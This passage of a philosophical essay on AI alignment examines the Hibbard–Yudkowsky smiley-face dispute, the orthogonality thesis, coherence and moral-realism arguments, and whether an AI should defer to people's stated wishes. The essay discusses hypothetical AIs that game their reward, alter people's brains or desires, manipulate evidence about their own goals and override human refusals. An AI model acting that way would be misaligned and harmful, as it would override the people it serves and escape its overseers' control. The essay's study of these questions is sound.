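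Yudkowsky's other answer was that a machine could counterfeit agreement too. In the message of 12 June, he imagined the galaxy filling with tiny molecular speakers that chirped their approval. Hibbard could say again that people would not count a speaker's chirp as agreement, but the machine would have to share that standard as well as know about it.

*Magical Categories* also considers what would happen if the machine learned Hibbard's concept of a smile perfectly. While it was weak, it would get smiles by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire a real human face into a permanent smile and make copies. The machine would be classifying these smiles correctly, so a better classifier would not prevent this. A machine that predicts people well would know how much this horrified them, but its reward would still depend only on smiling faces.

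Yudkowsky agreed to add a footnote about Hibbard's newer designs but thought they had the same fault. Critics who use smiles as the example make the plan look cruder than it was.

### What Hibbard conceded in 2012

In a short note of September 2012, Hibbard acknowledged a different error from the one Yudkowsky had accused him of. He wrote that an AI designed to value human satisfaction would maximise its reinforcement by modifying people so that it could more easily give them "long-term life satisfaction". He said that this idea ran through his 2001 column and his papers of 2004 and 2008, and that a new paper, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, replaced it. He called the error an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning, which he credited to the computer scientist Marcus Hutter and to Daniel Dewey, who had written about how an AI could learn what to value.

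He still rejected the claim that his machine would have tiled the galaxy with smiling faces. He called it an error and said his admission of the "true error" had made it moot.

The difference between the two failures matters to Hibbard's side of the argument. Smiley faces would earn the reward only if the machine counted them as happy people, and he never accepted that an intelligent machine would do so. But a machine could recognise people and their satisfaction perfectly and still alter their brains so that very little satisfied them. They would still be people, and they might really be satisfied. This failure is much closer to the euphoric drug of 2003 than to the mannequins.

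Better prediction makes this failure more likely, because the machine has to predict that altered people will be easier to satisfy. A less capable machine might never predict this, and would then keep looking for ways to improve people's lives without altering them.

### Belief, desire and the orthogonality thesis

Yudkowsky's objections concerned one design, but David Hume had argued for a more general version of the idea in the eighteenth century. He held that a belief cannot move anyone to act without a desire. A commuter who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry, and a child with the same belief may leave the umbrella at home because he wants to splash in puddles.

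Bostrom applied a similar distinction to artificial minds. His orthogonality thesis is that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal however intelligent or unintelligent it is. The name comes from geometry, where a point's position on one of two perpendicular axes doesn't determine its position on the other. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi.

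Someone who thinks wisdom is part of intelligence will find this definition too narrow. The disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence", because a machine without wisdom could still be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would need to know what those goals are. Hibbard can't consistently make this objection, because his own definition of intelligence also leaves open what a system values.

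Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might become highly intelligent without ever acquiring them. It might also work so differently from a human mind that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

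In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis by imagining an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the likely consequences of decisions. Engineers connect it to an AI with human-level ability and some goal G. This AI asks the Oracle what each of its options would lead to, then picks the one that best achieves G. Together, the two systems pursue G with superhuman foresight. A charity and a blackmailer could each use the same forecasts to pursue their own goals more effectively.

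So anyone who thinks that great foresight must bring good goals has to explain why nobody could build the Oracle, or why connecting it to a human-level AI with bad goals would fail. One possible explanation is that the human-level AI might not think of the best options to ask about. Another is that the Oracle might need goals of its own to decide what to investigate. These limits might weaken the combined system, but it isn't obvious why they would give it good goals.

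Armstrong also considers the claim that all superintelligent machines would end up with much the same morality. If that were true, a designer who wanted an immoral machine would always fail, even if they knew about this tendency and tried hard to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

An AI might still treat people well without caring about them. *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) examines three ways in which greater intelligence might lead to better behaviour: kindness might serve the AI's other goals, the AI might have a lasting disposition to be kind, or it might value human welfare for its own sake. The paper concludes that without deliberate design and the right conditions, none of these is sufficient or likely to arise in a highly intelligent AI.

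According to *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010), which reports on a talk by Fox, kindness out of self-interest depends on other people being able to monitor, reward and punish the agent, and they may be unable to do that to a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's mannequin-maker also behaves well out of self-interest while it is weak, and stops when it no longer has to.

### Prediction and steering

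The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restates the distinction as one between prediction and steering. Predicting means working out what will happen, and steering means choosing actions that bring about a particular outcome. The book's online supplement describes a standard way to score predictions, in which a system's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If it rains, a system that gave rain an 80% chance scores about −0.22, and one that gave it a 10% chance scores about −2.30.

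Weather forecasts can be scored against the weather that follows. Two systems trained on such scores will tend to move towards the same forecasts, because they are learning about the same world. No comparable observation can show a system which outcomes it should pursue unless someone first supplies a standard for judging them.

The lonely woman from the earlier example has asked her chatbot to talk with her every evening for as long as she likes. The chatbot can predict perfectly how her next year will go under each of three plans. Under plan A, it does as she asks. Under plan B, it keeps the conversations short and helps her join the choir. Under plan C, it arranges permanent pleasure stimulation for her. The table shows whether each plan meets her request (1 for yes, 0 for no), her average daily pleasure out of 10, and how many close friends she has at the end of the year.

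| Plan | Request met | Pleasure | Friendships |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: talk as she asks | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| B: help her join the choir | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| C: stimulate her brain | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Given the same forecast, the chatbot chooses A if its reward function counts only whether it met her request, B if the function counts only friendships, and C if the function counts only pleasure.

Combining the columns does not avoid the problem, because the winner depends on how much each column counts. If every point counts equally, A totals 7, while B and C tie at 10. If each friendship counts double, B wins with 14. If each friendship counts half, C wins with 10 against 8 for B. If the friendship weight is unchanged but meeting her request is worth 5 points, A wins with 11. These weights are judgements about what matters in her life, and the forecast contains none of them.

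A better forecast could change the decision. Suppose the chatbot finds that isolation gradually dulls the stimulation, so the true figure for pleasure under plan C is 5. A chatbot that cares only about pleasure would then choose the choir. Hibbard hoped that the facts would usually turn out this way, and for many ordinary pleasures they probably do. But friendship would still be only an instrumental goal, and the chatbot would drop it for a device that gave more pleasure.

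More hopefully, if prediction can be separated from steering, people could have excellent forecasts without handing the choice of goal to a machine, though they would then have to choose well themselves. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a review of the 2025 book, finds signs in recent AI development that prediction can improve a good deal further without the AI acquiring much desire to do anything else.

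### Possible is not the same as likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which agents could exist. Armstrong points out that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down could not function. He therefore defends a narrower version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is not too complex and does not refer to their own intelligence. He does not claim to have proved even this version for the machines people could build.

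The thesis does not imply anything about how common each kind of agent will be. A locksmith can cut a key to almost any shape, but people have keys cut to fit their locks. Similarly, Armstrong expects the makers of the first advanced AIs to aim for a narrow range of goals, though they may miss it. He thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

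The thesis therefore refutes the claim that any sufficiently intelligent machine must be benevolent, but it does not show that such a machine will probably be dangerous. It also does not refute Hibbard's whole plan, because he meant to supply the goal himself. To show the plan would fail, Yudkowsky needed the more specific arguments about drugs, mannequins and altered people, which concern what a powerful machine would do with that goal.

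Bostrom also thinks it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that cares only about the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. This prediction about engineering depends on how people build these systems. A programmer who writes a goal by hand will find pi much easier to specify than a good life, but the comparison is less clear for a system that learns its goals from people.

Armstrong also leaves aside how goals change as a mind develops. Even if almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, becoming intelligent might still tend to push a system's goals in a particular direction.

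## The case that intelligence itself shapes goals

A machine would have to learn a great deal before it could outwit people. Several philosophers and AI researchers think this learning would improve its goals as well as its forecasts. If they are right, a highly intelligent machine with a foolish goal is possible in principle but unlikely, and Hibbard had better reason to trust intelligence than his critics acknowledged.

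### A machine that knows what its makers meant

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore took Hibbard's side in the dispute over smiley faces. He attacked a similar story, in which programmers tell a machine to make people happy and it puts everyone on a permanent drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward, while they protest. Loosemore thought the machine in this story was incoherent:

1. The machine has a goal statement, "make people happy", and works out a plan, the drip.
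2. It is intelligent enough to know that its own reasoning can go wrong and that programmers make mistakes.
3. It has overwhelming evidence, including the protests, that the plan conflicts with what people mean by "happy".
4. It carries out the plan anyway, because the plan fits the literal wording of the goal.

He called the assumption behind the fourth step the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In an online discussion of his essay, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, he argued that a machine like this would behave incoherently all the time, so it "would never learn enough about the world to outsmart humanity".

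One commenter replied that the machine doesn't have to believe it is infallible. It would listen to the protests, update its beliefs and understand that its programmers now regarded its goal as a mistake. None of this would change its plan, because its goal is happiness as the code defines it, not what the programmers wanted. People on this side of the dispute use the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care" to describe this situation.

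An accountant who uses a tax loophole is in much the same position. She may know exactly what the legislators intended, and that knowledge may have helped her find the loophole. She is not being incoherent, because her aim is to lower her client's bill.

The machine could ignore its makers' intentions without being stupid at everything else. If it misjudges how much dopamine a pump can deliver, its plan fails by its own standard, so it has a reason to correct the error. Ignoring those intentions doesn't make the plan fail by that standard, so the machine could become very good at chemistry and at predicting protests without ever starting to do what its makers meant.

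Another commenter imagined a machine whose goal is to do whatever its programmers tell it will make people happy. If the programmers convinced it that it had misunderstood them, it would drop any plan based on the misunderstanding. But no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead, because its goal refers only to what the programmers say.

Loosemore's argument therefore works for machines whose goals already refer to what people mean. He wanted engineers to build such machines by giving the final goal no special status and limiting the machine's plans with many constraints drawn from context. He also thought they would have to, because the rigid planners in the doomsday stories behave too erratically ever to become dangerous. That argument is more promising than the charge of incoherence, but it is a prediction about which designs will work, and a rigid design might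 work well enough.

Another participant noticed that the two sides were using the word "goal" differently. One side pictured a goal with every detail fixed, such as "make humans happy" plus a huge file of data on what that means. The other pictured a goal that leaves the details to later investigation. If every complicated goal has to be open in this way, a machine will need its intelligence to work out what its goal is as well as how to achieve it.

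### Petersen's argument from coherence

The philosopher Steve Petersen, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), argues that complicated goals have to be open. Suppose a company tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paperclips as it can. Do staples count? Do clips 20 nanometres long, which could never hold a sheet of paper? Do ordinary clips count if nobody will ever use them, because the machine has turned all the paper and people into more clips? Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance but not all, so the machine would have to learn the rest of its goal.

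Learning a final goal seems impossible because of what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises the goal for a reason, it is judging the goal by some further standard, and that standard was already its real final goal. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has changed without learning anything.

Yet people seem able to change their goals for the better. Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, comes to value good cheer more than money, and readers think he is better for it. Petersen argues that people start with vague ends, such as happiness, and gradually make them specific, judging each version by how well it coheres with everything else they believe and want. The demand for coherence can guide them without itself being a goal. For example, a goal that both requires and forbids paperclips under 20 nanometres has to change, and so does a goal of making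 paperclips from a material that turns out not to exist.

Petersen then applies coherence to goals over time, using Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom thought such a man could be an excellent planner. Petersen doubts this, and borrows a more detailed version of the case from the philosopher Sharon Street. Her character Hortense books painful operations for Tuesdays to save on anaesthetic. Because she is indifferent only to *future* Tuesdays, she will be horrified when the day comes and will cancel unless she stops herself in advance, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. On Tuesday she will remember every detail of this plan and try to escape it. Hortense seems to change her goals twice a week, and Bostrom himself expects intelligent agents to prevent such changes.

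A coherent planner therefore needs its future selves to cooperate, but for software it may be unclear which systems those are. An AI could copy itself, swap memories with other programs or rewrite its own personality, so there may be no fact about whether the system that finishes a task is the one that planned it. Bostrom suggests grouping such systems by their shared goals, into what he calls "teleological threads".

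Petersen adds that these links also extend back to the machine's designers. The paperclip machine designs its successors to pursue its goals, just as its designers built it to pursue theirs. To find out what its goal is, it should ask why they wanted paperclips. They wanted to hold paper together, so it should make useful clips and not kill the people who need them.

The designer might be a mad scientist who wants revenge on a former boss and plans to turn everyone into paperclips. But other people's goals shaped hers, just as hers shaped the machine's, and Petersen thinks the machine would find no clear point at which to stop tracing these influences. It would then look for the most coherent way to combine everyone's goals, which he thinks is plausibly what ethical reasoning is.

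He estimates the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because each step in the argument is plausible but it is much less likely that all of them hold. If there were six steps, and each had an 82% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be 0.82⁶, or about 30%.

Petersen also makes an exception for simple goals. Programmers might be able to specify a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size. If a goal that simple were enough to drive a superintelligence, the machine would have nothing to learn about its goal, and his argument would offer no protection.

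### Where the coherence argument is weak

The philosopher Allan Gibbard had already raised a difficulty for arguments of this type when he answered Christine Korsgaard, who had argued that being consistent makes an agent moral. Gibbard thought there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants above all to maximise suffering. Such a man's plans need not conflict with each other or with the facts, and his aim may stay the same over time.

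Petersen relies on more than coherence, since he also appeals to the machine's believing that the lines between agents are blurred. But Caligula could also believe that nothing deep separates him from his victims, and conclude that suffering is equally worth producing wherever it occurs.

Street also used her Tuesday cases to defend the indifferent man. She describes someone who still feels pain on Tuesdays but is as calm about it as the Buddha, so he never has to fight himself when Tuesday arrives. Petersen agrees that he is coherent. Coherence therefore allows a strange preference that stays the same, even though it rules out Hortense's struggle with herself.

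The step from successors back to makers seems the weakest. A machine has a reason to keep its successors on course, because they will then bring about more of what it wants now. It has no similar reason to adopt its makers' purposes unless it already wants to serve them. People are in a similar position with evolution. As Petersen notes in *Machines learning values* (2020), sexual pleasure evolved to reward reproduction, but people have found ways to get the reward without reproducing. Someone who learns this from a biology book doesn't usually decide to have as many children as possible. The comparison is imperfect because evolution has no intentions to respect, but it shows that an intelligent being can understand the origin of its desires without taking that origin as a guide.

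In the 2020 paper, Petersen calls the comfort his earlier argument offered "pretty cold". He also describes a new danger, that machines that learn their goals might adjust what they want to suit the world, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking.

Suppose the lonely woman's chatbot is unsure whether its goal is to give her friendships or cheerful evenings. It can help her join the choir, which scores 5 if the goal is friendships and 2 if it is cheerful evenings, or play her comedies every night, which scores 1 and 9 respectively. It weights each score by the probability it assigns to that goal.

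| Chatbot's confidence that the goal is friendships | Choir | Comedies |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.1 | 3.4 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 8.2 |

At 70% confidence, the chatbot recommends the choir and expects a score of 4.1. If its confidence fell to 10%, it could expect 8.2 from the comedies. A chatbot that preferred the higher number would have a reason to look for evidence that she only wants to laugh, perhaps by asking her what she enjoys just after a funny scene. According to Petersen, the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter showed that one standard type of value-learning machine has this kind of incentive. They proposed a fix but were unsure how generally it would work.

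One way to avoid the problem is to give the machine a fixed goal that it knows only by description. Bostrom's example is the goal of realising whatever values someone has written down in a sealed envelope. The machine's beliefs about the contents would change as it learned more about the author, but its goal would stay the same. It would have little reason to harm people in the meantime, since the author probably wouldn't have wanted that. Better prediction would improve the machine's conduct, much as Hibbard hoped. The designers would still have to give the machine this goal, and someone would have to choose the values and write them down.

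### Values as a filter on what is worth considering

Petersen begins with a machine that already has a rough goal. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen argues that a machine could not become intelligent without a rich set of values, because prediction and valuation develop together.

His evidence comes partly from biology. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, the bad taste is both an evaluation and an implicit prediction that the berry will make the animal ill. Vision picks out dangers and opportunities and mostly ignores the background. Taste and vision evolved because they helped animals survive, so an animal never starts with a neutral picture of the world and then adds preferences to it.

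Heylighen's other argument is that values make computation manageable by telling an agent which few possibilities are relevant. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, so there are about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, ways a game could go, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, sequences to choose from. No computer could ever examine them all, so an agent has to ignore almost every possibility without looking at it.

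He applies this to the paperclip machine. If it had a single goal and nothing else to guide it, it would have to consider everything that might get in its way, including rust, termites, earthquakes and nesting birds. It would also have to consider how its precautions interact, since replacing wood with metal stops termites but introduces rust. On this view, the machine would never get far enough to threaten anyone.

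Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem because they produce continuations that resemble what people have written, and most writers follow ordinary moral norms. If a prompt begins "Killing innocent people is", the model is very likely to continue with a word such as "wrong". If a user asks a model to design a system that maximises paperclip production, it will suggest machinery and materials. He puts the probability that it will suggest human flesh as a raw material at zero. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because they learn values and knowledge from the same text.

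The computational argument shows that an agent needs something to narrow its search, but not that this has to be a concern for anyone's welfare. Petersen uses the chess program AlphaZero as an example of learning instrumental values. It played against itself for a few hours and learned, among other things, that a queen is worth more than a knight. These values let the program ignore nearly all of the 10⁸⁸ possible games, and they all serve the single goal of winning.

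Heylighen would answer that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, unlike real life. But a swindler operates in real life and is excellent at judging what is relevant. He notices who is lonely, who has savings and who has no relatives likely to suspect him, and he ignores details that don't help him. A kind neighbour might notice the same loneliness and invite the person to dinner.

Heylighen's own account of evolution includes many bad values. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness and that the instinct for dominance explains why history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. The people who planned those poisonings inherited the same kind of value system that he thinks intelligence requires, and it made them effective.

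Heylighen doesn't expect AI to share this instinct, because developers and users select AI systems for usefulness and not for their ability to compete for resources. That may be a good reason for optimism, but it depends on what people select for and not on what intelligence requires. He also warns that this selection favours sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, and cites reports of chatbots that encouraged users' delusions and suicidal thoughts.

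The argument about text is stronger than the argument about search because it concerns human values in particular. A language model has to learn a great deal about what people care about in order to predict their writing, and very little about arbitrary goals such as counting grains of sand. So its goals, if it has any, are likely to be much closer to human ones than a randomly chosen goal would be. But to predict human writing well, the model also has to learn to continue crime novels, propaganda and instructions for fraud.

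Which of these patterns guides a model's answers depends on the prompt and on later training. Heylighen acknowledges that a model's answers to different prompts may imply inconsistent values, and that developers need guardrails to stop it from helping criminals or using blackmail to reach a harmless goal. He also distinguishes the "acquired preferences" of current AI from the "inherent values" of living things, which persist without prompting. Experiments are needed to show how far acquired preferences govern what models do.

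Refuting the orthogonality thesis this way would require showing that an agent cannot learn certain abilities unless it has certain final goals. Dung sets this test in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and thinks current methods give some evidence against such a link. Engineers can train a system to score highly on almost any reward function, as long as rewards are not too rare, and some systems have become superhuman at collecting points in ways that make no sense as a way to play the game. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range of reward functions could also produce the much broader abilities of a superintelligence. If only rewards that reflect human concerns could produce them, Heylighen's view would gain a lot of support.

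The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to other people's interests may have a common root, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If so, a designer who removed a machine's moral sensitivity would also damage its general intelligence. Dung replies that a common root would at most give the machine an excellent understanding of morality, which would let it write the best ethics papers in the world even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

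### Moral knowledge and the motive to act on it

Dung's reply assumes that a mind can know what is right and have no wish to do it. Many philosophers deny this, and some of them also accept moral realism, the view that there are moral truths that do not depend on what anyone thinks. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström combined the two ideas into an argument that a superintelligence would have to be good:

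1. There are objective moral truths.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right.

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) compares the first two premises with mathematics. A human, an alien and an AI that prove the same theorem will agree on the result, and if moral truths are like theorems, they have a decent chance of agreeing about those too. Prediction, or at least enquiry, would then directly help an AI find the right goal. But proving a theorem doesn't motivate anyone to act, so the argument also needs the third premise, which philosophers call moral internalism.

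That premise is much less popular than realism. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, about 65% of those who specialise in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. If the same people answered both questions, the share who hold both views could be from about 7% to 41%. It would be about 27% if the two views were unrelated, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower.

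Many internalists claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. An AI might not meet that condition.

Even the strong version does not make a powerful machine safe, because it does not rule out a machine that talks expertly about morality and does harm anyway. Internalists accept that some people talk this way about right and wrong and are completely unmoved by it. They say that such people are only using the words, without making genuine moral judgements. According to Dung, internalists would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips.

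The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon suggest that a superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goals are sensible, as people can, and might realise that making paperclips is a waste of time. Dung agrees that it would have this ability but thinks it might have no motive to use it, since changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. He compares the goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people do not revise. The comparison is imperfect because hunger strikers put a cause above the need to eat, though they do so because they care about the cause.

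Sekatskaya, who is more hopeful than Dung, agrees that recognising an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it. On her view, people deserve praise for doing right only because they can do wrong. She thinks an advanced AI might nevertheless choose to keep a moral sense it had picked up from human culture. She imagines a "Psychopathy Pill" that would make people stop caring about babies and perhaps enjoy killing them. People with a moral sense would refuse the pill, even if they were offered a reward and were certain they would face no bad consequences.

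The example supports her claim about machines that already care. A machine that cared only about paperclips could, for the same reason, refuse a pill that would make it love babies. If realism is true and a machine follows the moral truth, people might not like the result because, as Sekatskaya points out, the machine would have to disobey its designers wherever their instructions conflicted with what it had discovered.

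*Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a machine whose only goal is to make tiny titanium cubes. Some readers feel that if the machine really knew what happiness was like, it would have to choose happiness. The page replies that the machine isn't mistaken about happiness. It chooses whatever leads to more cubes, and it correctly predicts that happiness won't. The page treats the sense that happiness needs no justification as a fact about how humans see the world, which a moral realist would dispute. But a realist who rejects internalism can accept everything the page says about the machine's behaviour.

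### Feeling what others feel

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, the philosopher David Pearce argues that a machine might predict every movement and word of a person in pain and still not know what the pain is like. He counts this as a failure of intelligence, because he thinks pain is as real a feature of the world as mass or charge. His "full-spectrum superintelligence" would represent other minds from a first-person perspective, and better than those minds represent themselves.

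Pearce's model is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see someone else touched feel the touch on their own bodies. He argues that nobody who feels other people's pain as their own could wantonly hurt them. He thinks ordinary selfishness depends on the illusion that the world centres on oneself. In his view, evolution favoured this illusion because it helped those who had it to reproduce, and a mind with a complete picture of the world would not have it.

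This is the most plausible case for knowledge that motivates by itself, because it is hard to imagine feeling agony and not wanting it to stop. It still assumes that pain motivates anyone who represents it, and Street's example of a man who is calm about his pain on Tuesdays suggests that someone can feel pain without minding it. Even wanting the pain to stop may not lead to helping the person in pain. Someone who can't bear to watch an operation can help the patient, but he can also leave the room. A machine that felt a stranger's pain could likewise stop observing the stranger, unless it also cared about pain it didn't feel.

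Pearce makes an exception for machines without feelings. He accepts that someone might program an insentient superintelligence to fill the universe with bliss or misery, and that it would have no insight into what it was doing. Gordon Worley, commenting on the essay, objects that the exception may be very wide. Humans feel empathy because they use the same mental machinery to model themselves and other people, which a superintelligence might not do. The reply concedes that an insentient AI could take over the world, but says only that it would not be intelligent in the full sense.

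For many practical purposes, a machine doesn't need intelligence in that sense. To keep the lonely woman talking until one in the morning, a chatbot has to predict when she will feel low and which words will hold her attention, but it doesn't have to feel low itself.

A machine that did share the woman's loneliness, and minded it, would want to end it. It might help her find friends, or it might alter her so that she no longer needed any. Pearce's superintelligence might well prefer to alter her. Pearce doubts that it would want humans to stay in their present form, and writes that it might "optimise your matter and energy into a blissful smart angel". He does not regard this as hurting anyone, but the woman asked for half an hour of company after dinner, and she might object to being altered instead.

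## The case for giving weight to what people say they want

A machine that cured the woman's loneliness by altering her would overrule her. In the June 2006 exchange about pleasure centres, Hibbard asked Robin Lee Powell why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something they clearly would not want. Powell replied, "Because *I* care about what people say they want." Powell wrote that Hibbard's machine cared only about what made people happy, and that no patch would fix that.

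Hibbard answered that what people say is a very important part of how they express their emotions, and that the machine would recognise this as well as people do. He also expected the machine to develop its own moral system, because it would have extreme sympathy and liking for people and interact with them constantly. He thought the most moral parts of himself and others came from concern for other people's happiness.

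So Hibbard's machine would listen, but it would treat speech as evidence of how someone feels. Powell thought that what people say matters in its own right. Suppose the machine is 95% sure that a man would be happier if it moved him out of the village where he has always lived. It asks him, and he refuses. The machine knows that 20% of the people who would be happier after such a move refuse it, and so do 90% of those who would be less happy. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives its new confidence:

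> (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81

The machine is still fairly sure, so it may well move him. If it had been 99.9% sure at the start, it would still be 99.6% sure after he refused. If it could already predict his happiness perfectly, it would learn nothing from his refusal. So on Hibbard's view a person's words matter less as the machine's predictions improve, while on Powell's view they matter just as much as before.

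As Hibbard could reply, the machine's forecast would include how much people hate being forced to move. But resentment often fades, and if the machine predicted that the man would get over it within a month, it would count only a month of resentment.

### Whose decision it is

One reason to distrust paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good, is that people are bad at it. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warns that humans are too unreliable at predicting each other's deeper wishes and have too strong an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives. He writes that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He makes an exception for parents and children, and thinks a superintelligence would call for different precautions.

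Respecting people's stated refusals can also reduce the harm from a planner's mistakes. Suppose a planner wants to move 1,000 villagers and is confident that every one of them will be happier. It is right about 950, who would gain 1 point each, and wrong about 50, who would lose 30 points each. If it moves everyone, the total is 950 − 1,500 = −550. If the villagers can refuse, and do so at the rates given above, 760 of the first group and 5 of the second will move, and the total is 760 − 150 = 610. Letting them refuse helps even though 190 people refuse a move that would have been good for them, and even if the planner never finds out that it was wrong.

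Both of these reasons weaken as prediction improves. If the planner had been right about all 1,000 villagers, the veto would have lost 200 points. But the villagers would also need to know that the planner's forecasts were accurate and that it was aiming at their happiness, and they may have no good way to check either.

The remaining reason applies even if nobody has made a mistake. The man in the village might accept the forecast that he would be happier elsewhere and still think the decision is his. John Stuart Mill argued in 1859 that a person's own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, even if it isn't the best in itself. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will reject this, and better forecasts could not settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree about everything that will happen to the man.

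### When people ask for the wrong thing

Yudkowsky's example of ignorance is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A would follow his words but wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

Someone who knows the diamond is in box B could advise Fred to ask for that box, open both boxes to show him, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let Fred make the mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. All of these responses rest on the same prediction, that an empty box will disappoint Fred, but they treat him very differently. The first two inform him and leave the choice to him. Ignorance is therefore a weak reason for overriding people when there is time to inform them.

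Addiction is a harder case, because an addict may know exactly what the next dose will do and still ask for it. He may also say that he wishes he didn't want it. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) gives a milder example, Mary, who wants cake but would like to stop wanting it. Philosophers call a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. An AI trying to do what Mary says she wants would have to decide which of these two desires to serve.

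People also adapt their wishes to what they can get. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum on this point. A woman whose family never let her go to school may sincerely say that she has no interest in learning to read. Taking her at her word could leave her with the results of an injustice. But outsiders have often used the same reasoning to dismiss what poor people say they want, and letting a machine dismiss every wish it disagreed with would be dangerous.

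Even people who seem sure of their wishes may not know the reasons for them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men looked at photographs of two women's faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The researchers sometimes used sleight of hand to give a man the photograph he had rejected. Few of the men noticed, and the rest readily explained why they preferred that face. One said he liked the woman's smile, although the woman he had chosen looked solemn. This is good evidence that people invent reasons, but weaker evidence about choices that matter more to them, such as where to live.

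A machine that aimed only to satisfy people's wishes could do so by changing them. Muehlhauser and Helm argue that it might satisfy wishes better by rewiring people to want only to lie quietly on the ground than by building a world that suits their present desires. Hibbard conceded in 2012 that his own machine would have the same incentive. Stated wishes can therefore limit a machine only if it is not free to influence them, and a persuasive chatbot can influence them without touching anyone's brain.

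### A life inside a machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes in her brain would feel that she was writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing she was in a tank. Nozick thought people had good reason not to plug in for life. They want to do certain things as well as feel they are doing them, they want to be a certain kind of person, and they want contact with something real.

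If they are right to refuse, a life can be full of pleasure and still not go well. The thought experiment is also a problem for Hibbard's switch from pleasure to life satisfaction. The switch ruled out leaving people's pleasure centres on, but the lonely woman could join a choir inside Nozick's machine, make friends and sincerely report that her life was full of love and meaningful work. That would count as success only if the designers wanted her to feel that she had friends, whether or not she really did.

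Hedonists still have replies, though *In Defense of Happiness*, which answers Nozick on their behalf, admits that most philosophers consider hedonism only long enough to dismiss it. A hedonist might say that people refuse the machine because they expect it to break down, but Nozick can stipulate that it won't. A better reply is that caring about reality usually makes people happier, so they keep caring about it even in an imaginary case where it wouldn't. That may explain how people came to care about reality, but they could still be right to care about it.

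The example also shows why it isn't enough to predict that someone will be glad afterwards. The woman might refuse to enter the machine, but once inside she would never complain. An AI that evaluated its actions by her later approval would correctly predict how she would feel and put her in the machine against her will.

### What a better-informed person would want

Informed-preference theories keep a person's own wishes as the standard but correct them for ignorance and confusion. In Railton's 1986 version, what is good for someone depends on what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want his actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. An informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

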